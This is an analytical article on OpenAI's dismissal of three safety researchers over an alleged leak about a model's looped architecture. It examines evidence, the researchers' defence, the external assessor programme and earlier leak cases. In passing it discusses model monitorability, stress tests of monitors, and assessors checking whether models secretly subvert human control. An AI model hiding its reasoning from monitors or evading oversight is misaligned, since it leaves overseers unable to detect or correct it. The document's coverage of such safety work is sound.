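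WeRide's opponents fared much worse. On 22 March 2019, the court issued an injunction prohibiting AllRide from destroying relevant material. In April, Wang told AllRide that it "better try" DingTalk, and employees began to use its disappearing messages. AllRide also kept a setting that deleted every email after 90 days, and wiped the laptops of employees who left. From the 15 people whose records mattered, it could recover between 85 and 582 emails for each month from July 2018 to February 2019, compared with thousands for later months. The court ended the case against AllRide, Wang and Huang without a trial on the facts. DingTalk was only a small part of this destruction, so the ruling does not show what the court would have done about disappearing messages alone.

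The lost emails included weekly reports from AllRide's engineers on the code they were writing. The court reasoned that these reports would probably have either resolved the doubts about AllRide's story or confirmed WeRide's theory that AllRide had produced fake code. It did not claim to know which, but it held the loss against AllRide because the company had destroyed the emails when it had a duty to keep them.

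In a January 2024 press release, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, announced that their standard demands for documents would explicitly cover disappearing messages. They warned that failure to produce these messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges. The obligation applies to companies and individuals involved in a government investigation or a lawsuit, and does not prohibit disappearing messages at other times.

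### Whether the researchers had a duty to keep their messages

Neither Free Press Journal nor CBS News reports that the researchers had received a legal hold (an instruction to keep records for a lawsuit) or mentions a lawsuit or government demand that covered their chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information, which is different from destroying evidence. An employer can forbid disappearing messages for work even when no court would require keeping them, but breaking such a rule would not show that an employee had leaked anything.

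The researchers could have had a duty to preserve their messages even though no legal hold has been reported. In the WeRide case, the court decided that Huang's duty began on 31 July 2018, three and a half months before he received a warning letter. WeRide told him that day that he would lose his job for trying to recruit its staff, and over the next two days he searched the internet for the legal consequences. A researcher who knew in September that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak, and who had reason to expect a lawsuit over it, might have had a similar duty. The published accounts do not establish what any of the three knew before the phone inspections. Messages that disappeared in August, before the article appeared, would be much harder to hold against them.

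After the inspections, both sides had more reason to expect a legal dispute, but any disappearing-message timers were still running. Turning off a timer affects only later messages, so messages already counting down would still have disappeared within four weeks of being sent or read. Unless somebody photographed or copied what the security staff saw, most of it had probably disappeared by the time the Journal published its account on 22 October.

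## The article, the proposal, the memo and the executive's email

Because disappearing messages leave little behind, the stronger evidence in OpenAI's inquiry probably lies in documents and the logs of who opened them. Published accounts mention four documents: The Information's September article, an internal proposal on preserving monitorability, a board-level memo and an email to an executive. OpenAI has not released the proposal, the memo or the email, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from people with a stake in the dispute.

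### Who told The Information about Astra's design

OpenAI had good reason to think the article drew on inside knowledge. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that The Information attributed its account of recurrent depth to an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". That phrase fits an OpenAI employee better than an outsider who had heard about the design from one, though journalists use such descriptions loosely.

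Some of the article came from OpenAI. The Information attributes to the company the claim that Astra was better at coding and at operating computer applications, and Shopifreaks mentions an OpenAI blog post from the same day that promised extra monitoring. How the reporter learned the name of the technique is harder to explain without a leak. An outsider can judge from a model's answers how much it works out without writing its reasoning down. Greenblatt did so in a post that TNW quotes, writing that Astra seemed to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head". But nobody can tell from answers alone whether a model loops through its layers or has more of them. Somebody who knew the design must have described it to the reporter, directly or through someone else.

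The article could have been right about the technique but misleading about its effects, which would explain why OpenAI was looking for the source even though Pachocki complained about "confused reporting". According to Kahn, several OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of the looped design, which implies that it was using one. Pachocki also promised to share more about Astra's architecture later, so OpenAI was willing to publish some of this information itself, at a time of its choosing.

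Free Press Journal does not explain how OpenAI's search for the source led to these three people. The article may have cast suspicion on safety staff because it included employees' fears that rivals would take the technique further, which Balesni's work on agreements between companies was meant to prevent. But the engineers who built Astra, the staff who tested it and the managers who approved its release presumably knew about the design too, and any of them could have passed on a colleague's worries.

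The three deny being the source. Korbak and colleagues write that they do not know who was, and that they had no reason to leak because the article undermined their own work on limits between companies. The argument about motive has some force. A company is more likely to accept a limit if it believes its rivals are holding back, and a report that OpenAI had started looping its models gave OpenAI's rivals a reason to follow. Several experts told Kahn they feared this outcome, and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said publicly that the reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability". So Pachocki and the fired employees agreed about the harm the article might do. But that harm does not show what the source intended, because a person who leaks to raise an alarm may expect publicity to stop a practice and realize too late that it has spread it.

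### Greenblatt's contact with the journalist

Greenblatt says that a journalist contacted him and that he passed nothing on. He says his only comment was to ask that the article describe a blog post of his, which it cited, as already public. The request makes sense if he was worried that readers would mistake an existing post for a new disclosure about Astra. A reporter can cite a public post without its author's help, so the citation is not evidence that Greenblatt was a source.

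It is unclear which post he means. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is close in subject, but it came out on 10 September, nine days after the article. An earlier post with a clear publication date would show that the cited material was public, but not who had described recurrent depth.

The journalist's approach could also change how any messages from late August should be interpreted. Reporters often outline a story when they ask for comment. If this reporter mentioned recurrent depth, Greenblatt could have learned about the design from The Information and then asked someone at OpenAI whether it was true. Security staff who found that conversation in September would have seen an outside researcher and an employee discussing Astra's architecture shortly before the article appeared. The published accounts describe no such exchange.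 If there was one, the times of the messages would show whether the reporter or the employee first raised the subject with Greenblatt.

Greenblatt's public reaction does not settle the matter. Hashim quotes him as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Someone who had just learned of the design would plausibly write that, but so would a source who wanted to hide his part in the story. His messages with the journalist would be better evidence. If he published them with their dates, they would confirm or contradict his account of that conversation, although they could not rule out another conversation.

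### The monitorability proposal

Greenblatt also says OpenAI's suspicion came from confusing two documents. According to him, the version of the monitorability proposal he saw had been cleared for sharing and contained no sensitive details, while the other document contained architecture information.

Balesni's statement that he removed sensitive details before sharing materials is consistent with this. However, the letter does not name the proposal, and "checked in with his reporting line" could mean anything from mentioning the work at a weekly meeting to getting written approval for each document. The letter also does not identify who decided which details were sensitive. If Balesni decided alone, a security officer might have chosen differently.

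Redwood Research's public proposal suggests what a shareable version might look like. Redwood asks companies to report a formal measure of their models' depth, called "opaque serial depth", which they could give as a multiple of the depth of an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download. Outside evaluators could verify the figure without seeing the architecture by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them. Redwood also suggests testing how well a model performs when it cannot write out its reasoning. If a new design improves that score much more than it improves the model's overall ability, the model is probably doing more of its reasoning without writing it out.

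Redwood wants the reports to cover internal research prototypes as well as released models, and wants companies to indicate how much of their research effort goes into designs that could hide reasoning. The template itself is harmless, but a competitor could learn a good deal about OpenAI's plans from a version with its figures filled in. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's internal proposal resembled Redwood's. Even a resemblance would not prove that Greenblatt had seen secrets, because Redwood credits its main measure to Google DeepMind.

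The confusion that Greenblatt describes could have happened as follows. **The steps are hypothetical.**

1. An OpenAI researcher drafts a proposal to limit the depth of future models. To show what the limit would mean in practice, the draft describes the loop in a model under development and gives its depth.
2. The researcher makes a copy for outsiders, replaces those details with general wording and keeps the title.
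3. A manager approves the copy, and the researcher shows it to Greenblatt.
4. The original continues to circulate among executives, who add comments and further technical detail.
5. After The Information's article appears, security staff search the company's files for documents about Astra's loop and find the original.
6. On a researcher's phone, the staff see a message in which Greenblatt comments on "the proposal". The title matches the original, so they conclude that he has read the architecture details.

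The error in the last step is easy to make if the chat contains no copy of the file. The staff could avoid it by asking the researcher which version Greenblatt saw.

Both sides could also be partly right. The researcher might have deleted the sensitive passages from a shared online document instead of making a separate copy. Many document systems keep deleted text in a version history, which people with editing rights can open. Greenblatt could then have read only the clean text, as he says, while OpenAI correctly found that he had access to the architecture details.

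OpenAI probably holds most of the records that could decide between these possibilities.

| Record | What would support Greenblatt | What would support OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Someone removed the architecture details, or made a copy without them, before he saw the document | The details were still there when he saw it |
| Access logs | He opened only the cleared file | He opened the full file or its earlier versions |
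| Approval messages | A manager approved that version for him in advance | Nobody approved it, or the approval covered a different draft |
| Any copy Greenblatt kept | The text matches the cleared version | The text includes architecture details |

The version history and the approval messages need to be read together. A manager might have approved a clean draft on Monday, and the researcher might have added a paragraph on Tuesday before sending it. The approval would be genuine but would not cover the version Greenblatt received.

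Access logs also cannot show everyone who saw the proposal. Greenblatt worked in OpenAI's offices during METR's three visits, and if he read the proposal on an employee's screen, the logs would show only that employee's account. They would not record anything someone told him aloud.

Even with complete records, the two sides might argue over what counts as sensitive. Redwood Research concedes that its reporting scheme "would involve sharing some intellectual property". Pachocki revealed something about Astra's architecture when he wrote that its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but as chief scientist he was presumably allowed to. An employee who gave Greenblatt the same comparison a week earlier might have broken the rules. The approval messages would therefore matter even if the version Greenblatt saw contained very little technical detail.

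### The board-level memo

Much less is known about the memo. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues mention "allegations about a shared board-level memo" among the rumours that followed their dismissal. The letter is good evidence that the allegation was circulating by 8 October, but it does not show who started it, who wrote the memo, what it contained or whether it left the company.

The three call the allegation "a mistaken assumption" without specifying the mistake. They might mean that nobody shared the memo, that somebody shared a different document, or that the memo contained nothing sensitive. Greenblatt's account supports the second reading. Balesni was discussing the work on monitorability with board members, so a memo for the board could easily have covered the same material as the proposal, perhaps in the same words. If so, the memo may be the document that Greenblatt says OpenAI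 confused with the version he saw. Neither his account nor the letter has enough detail to confirm this.

According to the letter, nobody at OpenAI ever raised the memo with the three. If OpenAI relied on it when deciding to fire them, that was a serious omission, because they were best placed to identify the shared document and never got the chance. The company may have had reasons to keep quiet, perhaps to avoid revealing what its investigators had found. Or the memo may have played no part in the decision, and employees may have come up with the story afterwards to explain three sudden departures. Notes from the September meetings and the dismissals would show whether anyone asked about the memo.

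When Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) reviewed the coverage on 3 October, OpenAI had not said what information the researchers shared. The memo is therefore a weak basis for any conclusion about a leak. It plausibly exists, but the claim that somebody improperly shared it rests on a rumour that the three researchers dispute.

### Wang's access to an executive's email

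The email is a separate matter from the suspected leak to Greenblatt. According to the letter, Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting through delegated access, which lets one person read another's mail from their own account. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it. IT did not, and she could not remove it or log out herself.

The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own, and nothing showed whom each was meant for. She clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access to the executive's email.

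Wang acknowledges opening an email that was not meant for her. Whether she opened it by accident and what she did next are still unresolved. Her prompt report counts in her favour, since someone secretly reading an executive's mail would have little reason to draw attention to it. She might still have reported it if she thought the system had recorded the click, but if she had earlier asked for her access to be removed, that would be hard to reconcile with a plan to spy.

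Her account is easier to check than anything Greenblatt or Balesni says about the proposal, because nearly every step should have left a dated record. If her account is true, IT should have her first request from before the click and her second from soon after it, and the executive should have her message. Business email systems can also log which messages a delegate opens, and when.

If the two inboxes really were mixed together, Wang probably opened other messages addressed to the executive by mistake, so several opened emails in those logs would not disprove her account. Searches for particular subjects, downloaded attachments or forwarded messages would be much harder to explain as accidents. If the click came within a few days of her first request, the fault would lie mainly with IT. After several months, OpenAI could reasonably ask why she had not pressed harder, although that would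 be a complaint about carelessness rather than dishonesty.

OpenAI has given no detailed public reply. The word "accessing" in its 1 October statement may refer to the email. The company defended the dismissals again on 9 October, the day after the letter set out Wang's version. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI said it had not fired the three for raising safety concerns. In that response, as Bot Mutiny reports it, OpenAI neither disputed nor accepted Wang's sequence of events.

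## What OpenAI, the three researchers and Greenblatt say

In most of the dispute, as with Wang's email, the researchers and Greenblatt make specific claims under their own names, while OpenAI makes general ones. Most of the detail on OpenAI's side comes from unnamed sources.

### OpenAI's public statements

On 1 October an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that an investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct. It repeated that phrase to TechCrunch a week later and added that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny. By 8 October OpenAI was alleging on the record that information had left the company, which it had not clearly alleged in its first statement.

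OpenAI also gave TechCrunch an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three for their contributions to AI safety and denied any retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken, how the dismissals had come about and how it protects employees who raise safety concerns.

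OpenAI made its fullest public statement in a post on X on Friday 9 October, the morning after the researchers published their letter. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the opening: "Last week we parted ways with Jasmine, Mikita, and Tomek". OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and wrote that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it agreed with the letter's ethos on keeping frontier models monitorable.

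In its post, OpenAI called the policies "clear" but did not identify any of them. A day earlier, the researchers had written in their letter that OpenAI's rules "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

The 9 October post appears to be OpenAI's last direct statement on the dismissals. The company published a good deal about outside evaluators in November, but it does not seem to have added to its case against the three researchers since the Journal's article of 22 October.

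| OpenAI's position | The reply |
|---|---|
| The three violated clear policies on sensitive information | Some of the policies were still in draft, and the three followed the norms of the time |
| The misconduct formed a pattern and went beyond outside sharing | The three describe separate matters: contact with METR, work with other companies, and one email opened by accident |
| Design details may have reached The Information through Greenblatt | The three deny being the source, and Greenblatt denies passing anything on |
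| The firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns | Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests |
| OpenAI encourages employees to speak up | Wang says that anyone who does so "could be next, without being told why" |

The two accounts in the first row may be compatible, because OpenAI refers to policies while Korbak and colleagues mostly refer to norms. Their letter says, in careful wording, that Korbak "made every effort" to stay within the policies as they then stood, and that the three do not "believe" they went outside the mandates of their jobs. In many offices, the written rules are stricter than common practice, and managers know it. If that was so at OpenAI, the researchers could have broken a policy while behaving like their colleagues. The dispute would then be about whether a company may fairly dismiss people for a practice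 it had tolerated.

### Why OpenAI might say so little

OpenAI may have much better evidence than it has shown, so its silence is only weak evidence that it found nothing. If the security staff found a message giving the number of times Astra's layers repeat, publishing it would confirm the number to every competitor. Even a summary would reveal which design details the company wants to protect. The evidence might also include statements from colleagues who spoke in confidence, or private messages from uninvolved people. Employers rarely discuss individual dismissals, and one that expects a lawsuit has another reason to say little.

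Dismissal can also be defended without proving a leak. A company with valuable secrets relies on its employees to use channels that it can check afterwards. If a researcher discusses work in an app that deletes the conversation, the company can't check what information was shared. Every deleted message may have been innocent, but the company has only the researcher's word for that, during an inquiry in which somebody has certainly told a reporter something. On this view, "breach of trust" is a fair description of what happened, and OpenAI does not have to publish a secret document to prove it.

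I find no similar excuse for withholding the name of the policy.

OpenAI could name a rule without revealing any architecture. It also could have told the three researchers in private exactly what they had done wrong without losing any secrets, since they already know what was in their own messages.

OpenAI could presumably also show evidence it cannot publish, such as Signal messages, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce, a non-profit research lab that will examine OpenAI's safety tests, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will give this committee its complete findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version. The three researchers addressed their letter to a committee of the same name. As of 11 October, Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either side's account.

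### The reason each researcher reports

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for communicating with METR and a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He says the company put nothing in writing, and Chan says Korbak received no further details.

As Korbak reports it, the complaint concerns how he communicated and leaves open what he disclosed, so it could be true even if he leaked nothing. For example, if he had used Signal instead of his work account to warn METR that one batch of transcripts was incomplete, he might have broken a rule about channels without revealing anything OpenAI wanted to hide. The complaint could also be the mildest part of a longer list. Outsiders cannot tell, because the only account of the conversation is Korbak's.

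If the "third party" was Greenblatt, it is also unclear whether he counted as an outsider, because he had ties to both METR and Redwood Research. He was one of the investigators OpenAI had invited in, but he was also chief scientist of Redwood, which OpenAI had not invited. Korbak could reasonably have thought he was messaging METR about the agents' transcripts, and a security officer with a list of approved organisations could just as reasonably have treated Greenblatt as an outsider.

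Balesni says OpenAI objected to how much he talked with outside safety organisations. His work was to negotiate commitments between companies, so the complaint is odd unless he went beyond what his managers had agreed to. He says he had senior support for the project he managed, but that does not establish how often he could speak to outsiders, or about what. Neither side has described a limit that he exceeded.

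Wang, by contrast, wrote in a thread on X that OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. "None of this was hidden," she added.

### Whether one leak inquiry could produce three reasons

A leak investigation could have led to all three researchers. Investigators would probably list the people who knew about the design, then those who had contact with outsiders, then anyone with unusual access to executives' files. Korbak and Balesni would be on the second list and Wang on the third, because an executive's inbox is a likely place to find plans for a new model. Such an investigation can also turn up misconduct unrelated to the leak, which is consistent with OpenAI's reference to a wider pattern of misconduct.

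But none of the three reports hearing that OpenAI had identified them as The Information's source. If the investigators had found the source among them, it would be strange to dismiss that person over the choice of a messaging app. The more natural reading is that OpenAI couldn't prove who leaked, or decided not to say, and dismissed the three for other things it learned during the investigation, which an employer may consider serious enough. The dismissals and the stated reasons for them don't prove that OpenAI caught its leaker.

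All three reasons come from the people OpenAI dismissed, who have an interest in reporting the least damaging version and may have heard more than they have repeated. OpenAI could correct them without revealing any secret, for instance by saying that Wang's dismissal did not rest on the email alone, but it has not publicly done so.

OpenAI's statements about the researchers as a group also don't distinguish between their cases. "They violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" fits an employee who sends design notes to an outsider, but it is a strained description of someone who clicks on the wrong email and reports it, if that is all Wang did.

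### Greenblatt's defence of the Signal chats

Greenblatt says his chats with the researchers came out of long-standing professional contacts. He says the messages contained no confidential material, and that some high-level discussion took place on calls.

The first claim is easy to believe, because Redwood researchers had been working with people now at OpenAI since at least the 2025 paper on monitorability, and people who have worked together for years will have each other's numbers. For the same reason, the existence of a chat is weak evidence of what happened in September 2026, although a long friendship can make people careless about what they tell each other.

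OpenAI is well placed to test the second claim for messages that survived until the phone inspections. If its staff found confidential information in one, the company could show that message to the researcher who sent it, or to the board committee, without publishing it. Neither OpenAI nor the unnamed sources behind the press reports has published a message that contradicts Greenblatt. The only evidence about messages that had already disappeared is what he and the researchers say.

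The calls, which Greenblatt brought up himself, are the weak point in his account. A call leaves at most an entry in a log, so nobody who wasn't on the call can check what "high-level" covered. The term could describe both "We're worried that the next models will be harder to read" and "the next model reuses its layers", but the second is the substance of The Information's article. The date of a call would also matter. An employee who told Greenblatt that Astra was harder to monitor would have been disclosing a secret on 25 August, but repeating the company's own safety report on 4 September.

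Greenblatt's admission about the calls makes him somewhat more credible on the rest, since someone inventing a defence would have done better to leave them out. But OpenAI suspected that he had learned about the design from the researchers, and he could have done so on the calls. His denial about the messages therefore does not clear the researchers, even if it is true.

### The claim that OpenAI punished their advocacy

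Balesni wrote on X that he believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The Associated Press opened its article by attributing this accusation to all three, but it does not appear in their joint letter. There they object to the abruptness of the dismissals and to unclear rules, and worry that OpenAI will use the affair as a pretext to restrict outside evaluators. The retaliation claim is therefore an inference by Balesni alone, and he has also expressed doubt about the motive. Wang's warning to her former colleagues gives the claim some support.

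His wording is compatible with much of what OpenAI says. A researcher might tell someone at a rival company roughly how deep OpenAI's next model is, hoping to get both companies to accept a limit. That would put safety ahead of OpenAI's commercial interest, but it would also give away a secret. If OpenAI then fired the researcher, it could truthfully say the reason was mishandling information, and the researcher could truthfully say it was putting safety first. Nobody has shown that Balesni did anything like this, and he says he removed sensitive details from what he shared.

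The timing is weak evidence for either side. Balesni, Wang and Korbak had all posted on X in September about safety or about pacing AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's account of a CNBC report. But the three had started their paper on monitorability before they joined OpenAI, and the company hired them anyway. The new event in September 2026 was The Information's article, and that timing supports OpenAI's explanation. However, Astra came out in the same week. Until then, the campaign had been about preserving a property that OpenAI's models still largely had. After the release, it was an implied criticism of the company's most important product, and an executive who had tolerated it might have changed his mind.

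OpenAI's treatment of other critics is more informative. Nearly 400 of its employees had signed the petition on pacing, and there are no reports that it dismissed anyone for signing. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, had publicly endorsed the aim of avoiding unmonitorable designs, and OpenAI did not dismiss him. This counts against the claim that OpenAI fired the three researchers just for holding that opinion. It does not rule out retaliation, because a company that wanted to retaliate might fire only the organisers.

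A fairer comparison would be with an employee who did the same things but never campaigned for anything, such as an engineer in the sales department who used disappearing messages with a customer's engineer during a leak inquiry. The advocacy made no difference to what happened to Korbak or Balesni if OpenAI would have fired that engineer too, but it probably did if OpenAI would only have sent a reminder about approved apps. OpenAI has not released any information about how it handled comparable cases.

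Wang's case is the strongest support for the retaliation claim, even though the reported Signal finding does not involve her. If her account is complete, OpenAI fired her for a single accidental click, reported within minutes. That would be a severe penalty at most companies, which raises the suspicion that the click was not the real reason.

OpenAI also disputes that Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The letter says he was "involved" in it, a looser claim than it makes for Korbak, the technical contact for METR. Both accounts could be honest if, for example, he had spent two afternoons answering a colleague's questions about misaligned agents but had not been on the staffing list.

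Whether Balesni took part affects how his contacts with Greenblatt look. If he did, he had the same reason as Korbak to talk to METR's team in August. If he did not, he has to justify those conversations by his work on commitments between companies, where the depth of future models was a natural topic. Lying about this would be foolish, because the letter went to oversight bodies that could ask his managers. Calendar invitations from August would probably show whether he took part.

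### The letter's recommendations and the claim of a chilling effect

The researchers said OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors and not use the dismissals as an excuse to back away from it. They also said that OpenAI should not pursue developments that make frontier models even harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety. Finally, they called on the company to support open discussion between its safety staff and outside organisations, with clear rules on how employees may take part, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

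According to the internal memo, OpenAI agrees with all three. Agreeing with the second commits the company to little, since it promised to keep investing in monitorability but did not promise to hold back a model that lacks it.

The letter also claims that the dismissals had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers no longer worked at OpenAI, so they were reporting what friends had told them or what they supposed their friends felt. The claim is plausible, because most employees would become more careful after learning that the company had looked at three well-known colleagues' phones and then fired them without saying which rule they broke. That caution could mean no longer discussing unreleased models on Signal, which is presumably what OpenAI wants, or no longer telling METR or a manager about a fault in a monitoring system, which is the loss the letter warns about.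 No public evidence shows which of these has happened.

The treatment of outside evaluators is easier to follow because the evaluators have published their terms. On 12 September Altman promised "employee-like access", after a similar pledge from Anthropic. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security staff were probably inspecting the phones that same week.

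### METR's access after the dismissals

The researchers feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it has not. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's first group of "embedded" assessors, outside researchers who work with its internal systems. METR was one of the four organisations, as was Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found.

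| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms it or OpenAI has described |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with limits on contact with employees |
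| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with public results on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In the summer, METR was studying a single incident. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it will be able to test saved copies of the model from different stages of training and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Its access to technical material has therefore grown since the dismissals. METR also carried out a stress test of OpenAI's monitors, and the two organizations have provisionally agreed on another.

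This is evidence that OpenAI did not see METR itself as the problem. If Korbak lost his job over his contact with METR, the company apparently objected to how he conducted it, which matches the explanation he says he was given.

Still, the access falls short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, welcomes the programme and calls the choice of assessors good, but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of 12 September. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, made under an agreement called the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

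### New rules for talking to employees

The limits on assessors' conversations with employees are the most relevant to the dismissals. OpenAI pre-approves certain employees to talk to Apollo's team. If any other employee approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

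A second rule bars Apollo from publishing a claim on an employee's word alone. If an approved engineer mentions, for example, that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records it has access to, or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from gossip and readers from mistakes. It also means that a single worried employee can help an outside investigator much less than Korbak could in August, when he was answering METR's questions directly.

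An employee who wants to raise a concern with Apollo without the company knowing now has no approved way to do so, unless OpenAI has already put that person on the list. But the rule is clear enough that a researcher in Korbak's position today would know whether a given conversation was allowed. The letter asked for openness and clear rules, and for Apollo's pilot at least, OpenAI has provided more clarity than openness. OpenAI does not appear to have published equivalent rules for contact with outside researchers who are not part of the programme, a group that would include most of Greenblatt's long-standing contacts.

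The dismissals may not explain all of this, because OpenAI already had the right to remove confidential material from METR's August report and set out its principles for assessors before it fired anyone. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The requirement to bring OpenAI into unapproved conversations looks most like a response to the Signal chats, but nobody at the company has publicly connected the two.

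Apollo has since become more critical. Apollo Research's November announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), described its right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential. By 4 December it was using that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That limit might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can secretly act against users. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and gives no detailed reply from OpenAI, but its report is consistent with the reservations Transluce and Von Arx expressed in November.

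## Other leak and espionage cases at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over an alleged leak, in a case that closely resembles the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. On 9 October 2026, just over a week after those three lost their jobs, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging an executive meeting room.

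### The 2024 dismissals

The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and, for a time, on safety. Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry comes from Aschenbrenner, so it may not describe how OpenAI treated Izmailov.

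According to Free Press Journal's article on the 2026 firings, Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the document was about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said he had checked it for sensitive material before sending it, and that asking outsiders to comment on safety ideas was normal at the company then. He said that when he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

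It is debatable whether that line was a secret. In July 2023 OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team four years to solve its problem, which implied a similar date. But a company may want to keep its planning assumptions private even when outsiders could guess them.

Aschenbrenner said that a company lawyer questioned him and that OpenAI searched his messages and documents from his time there, which is how it found the document he had shared. He said the lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, security and the government's role, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. Those questions go well beyond who received a document. An investigator might ask them to look for a motive, but an employee could easily take them as a test of his opinions.

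Aschenbrenner also said he had sent some directors a memo criticizing OpenAI's security and received a warning for it. He said the company later told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told The New York Times in 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

The researchers' defence in 2026 was much the same. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him which sentence it objected to, while Korbak and his colleagues say they never received anything so specific.

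Because of the 2024 case, anyone doing safety research at OpenAI after April 2024 could have known that sharing a document they considered harmless might get them fired, which was a good reason to get approval in writing. They could also have known that the company might read their work messages. That might have led someone to move candid conversations to Signal, whether or not they intended to leak anything.

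### Who runs leak inquiries

OpenAI has an insider-risk team, which looks for employees who might steal or mishandle the company's information. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had let some of the team's members go. The Financial Times reported the same year that OpenAI had tightened security more widely, including through a practice called "tenting", which allows employees on a project to discuss it only with others admitted to it.

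Tenting would make a leak inquiry easier to start, because the company has a list of everyone who was supposed to know about the project. It also means an employee can break the rules without telling anyone outside the company, for example by describing a model's design to a colleague who isn't on the list. OpenAI's 2026 complaint about "accessing and handling" information could cover a breach like that, although nobody has reported whether such a rule applied to Astra.

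None of this shows who held the September meetings. Free Press Journal refers only to OpenAI's security team, which could mean the insider-risk group or other security staff. The 2025 changes also don't show that the company had become stricter with safety researchers in particular.

### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found an audio recorder on about 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. The television was in a room where, according to the complaint, executives often discussed proprietary research and product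 plans.

OpenAI then investigated before calling in the FBI, and described its methods more openly than it has for the phone inspections. According to the Associated Press report *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026), the company said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and trace its origin. Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on nearly a dozen occasions in September, although he had no authority to use the room. There was no camera in the room when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI added one, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television the following week.

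The complaint also says that Alfozan left a bag unattended in another room on 5 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), OpenAI staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

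Prosecutors allege that Alfozan made secret recordings, and have charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. They do not have to prove that he passed anything to Saudi Arabia or to a competitor, and the complaint contains no explanation of what he wanted the recordings for. OpenAI fired him but said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer data.

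### The dispute over his release

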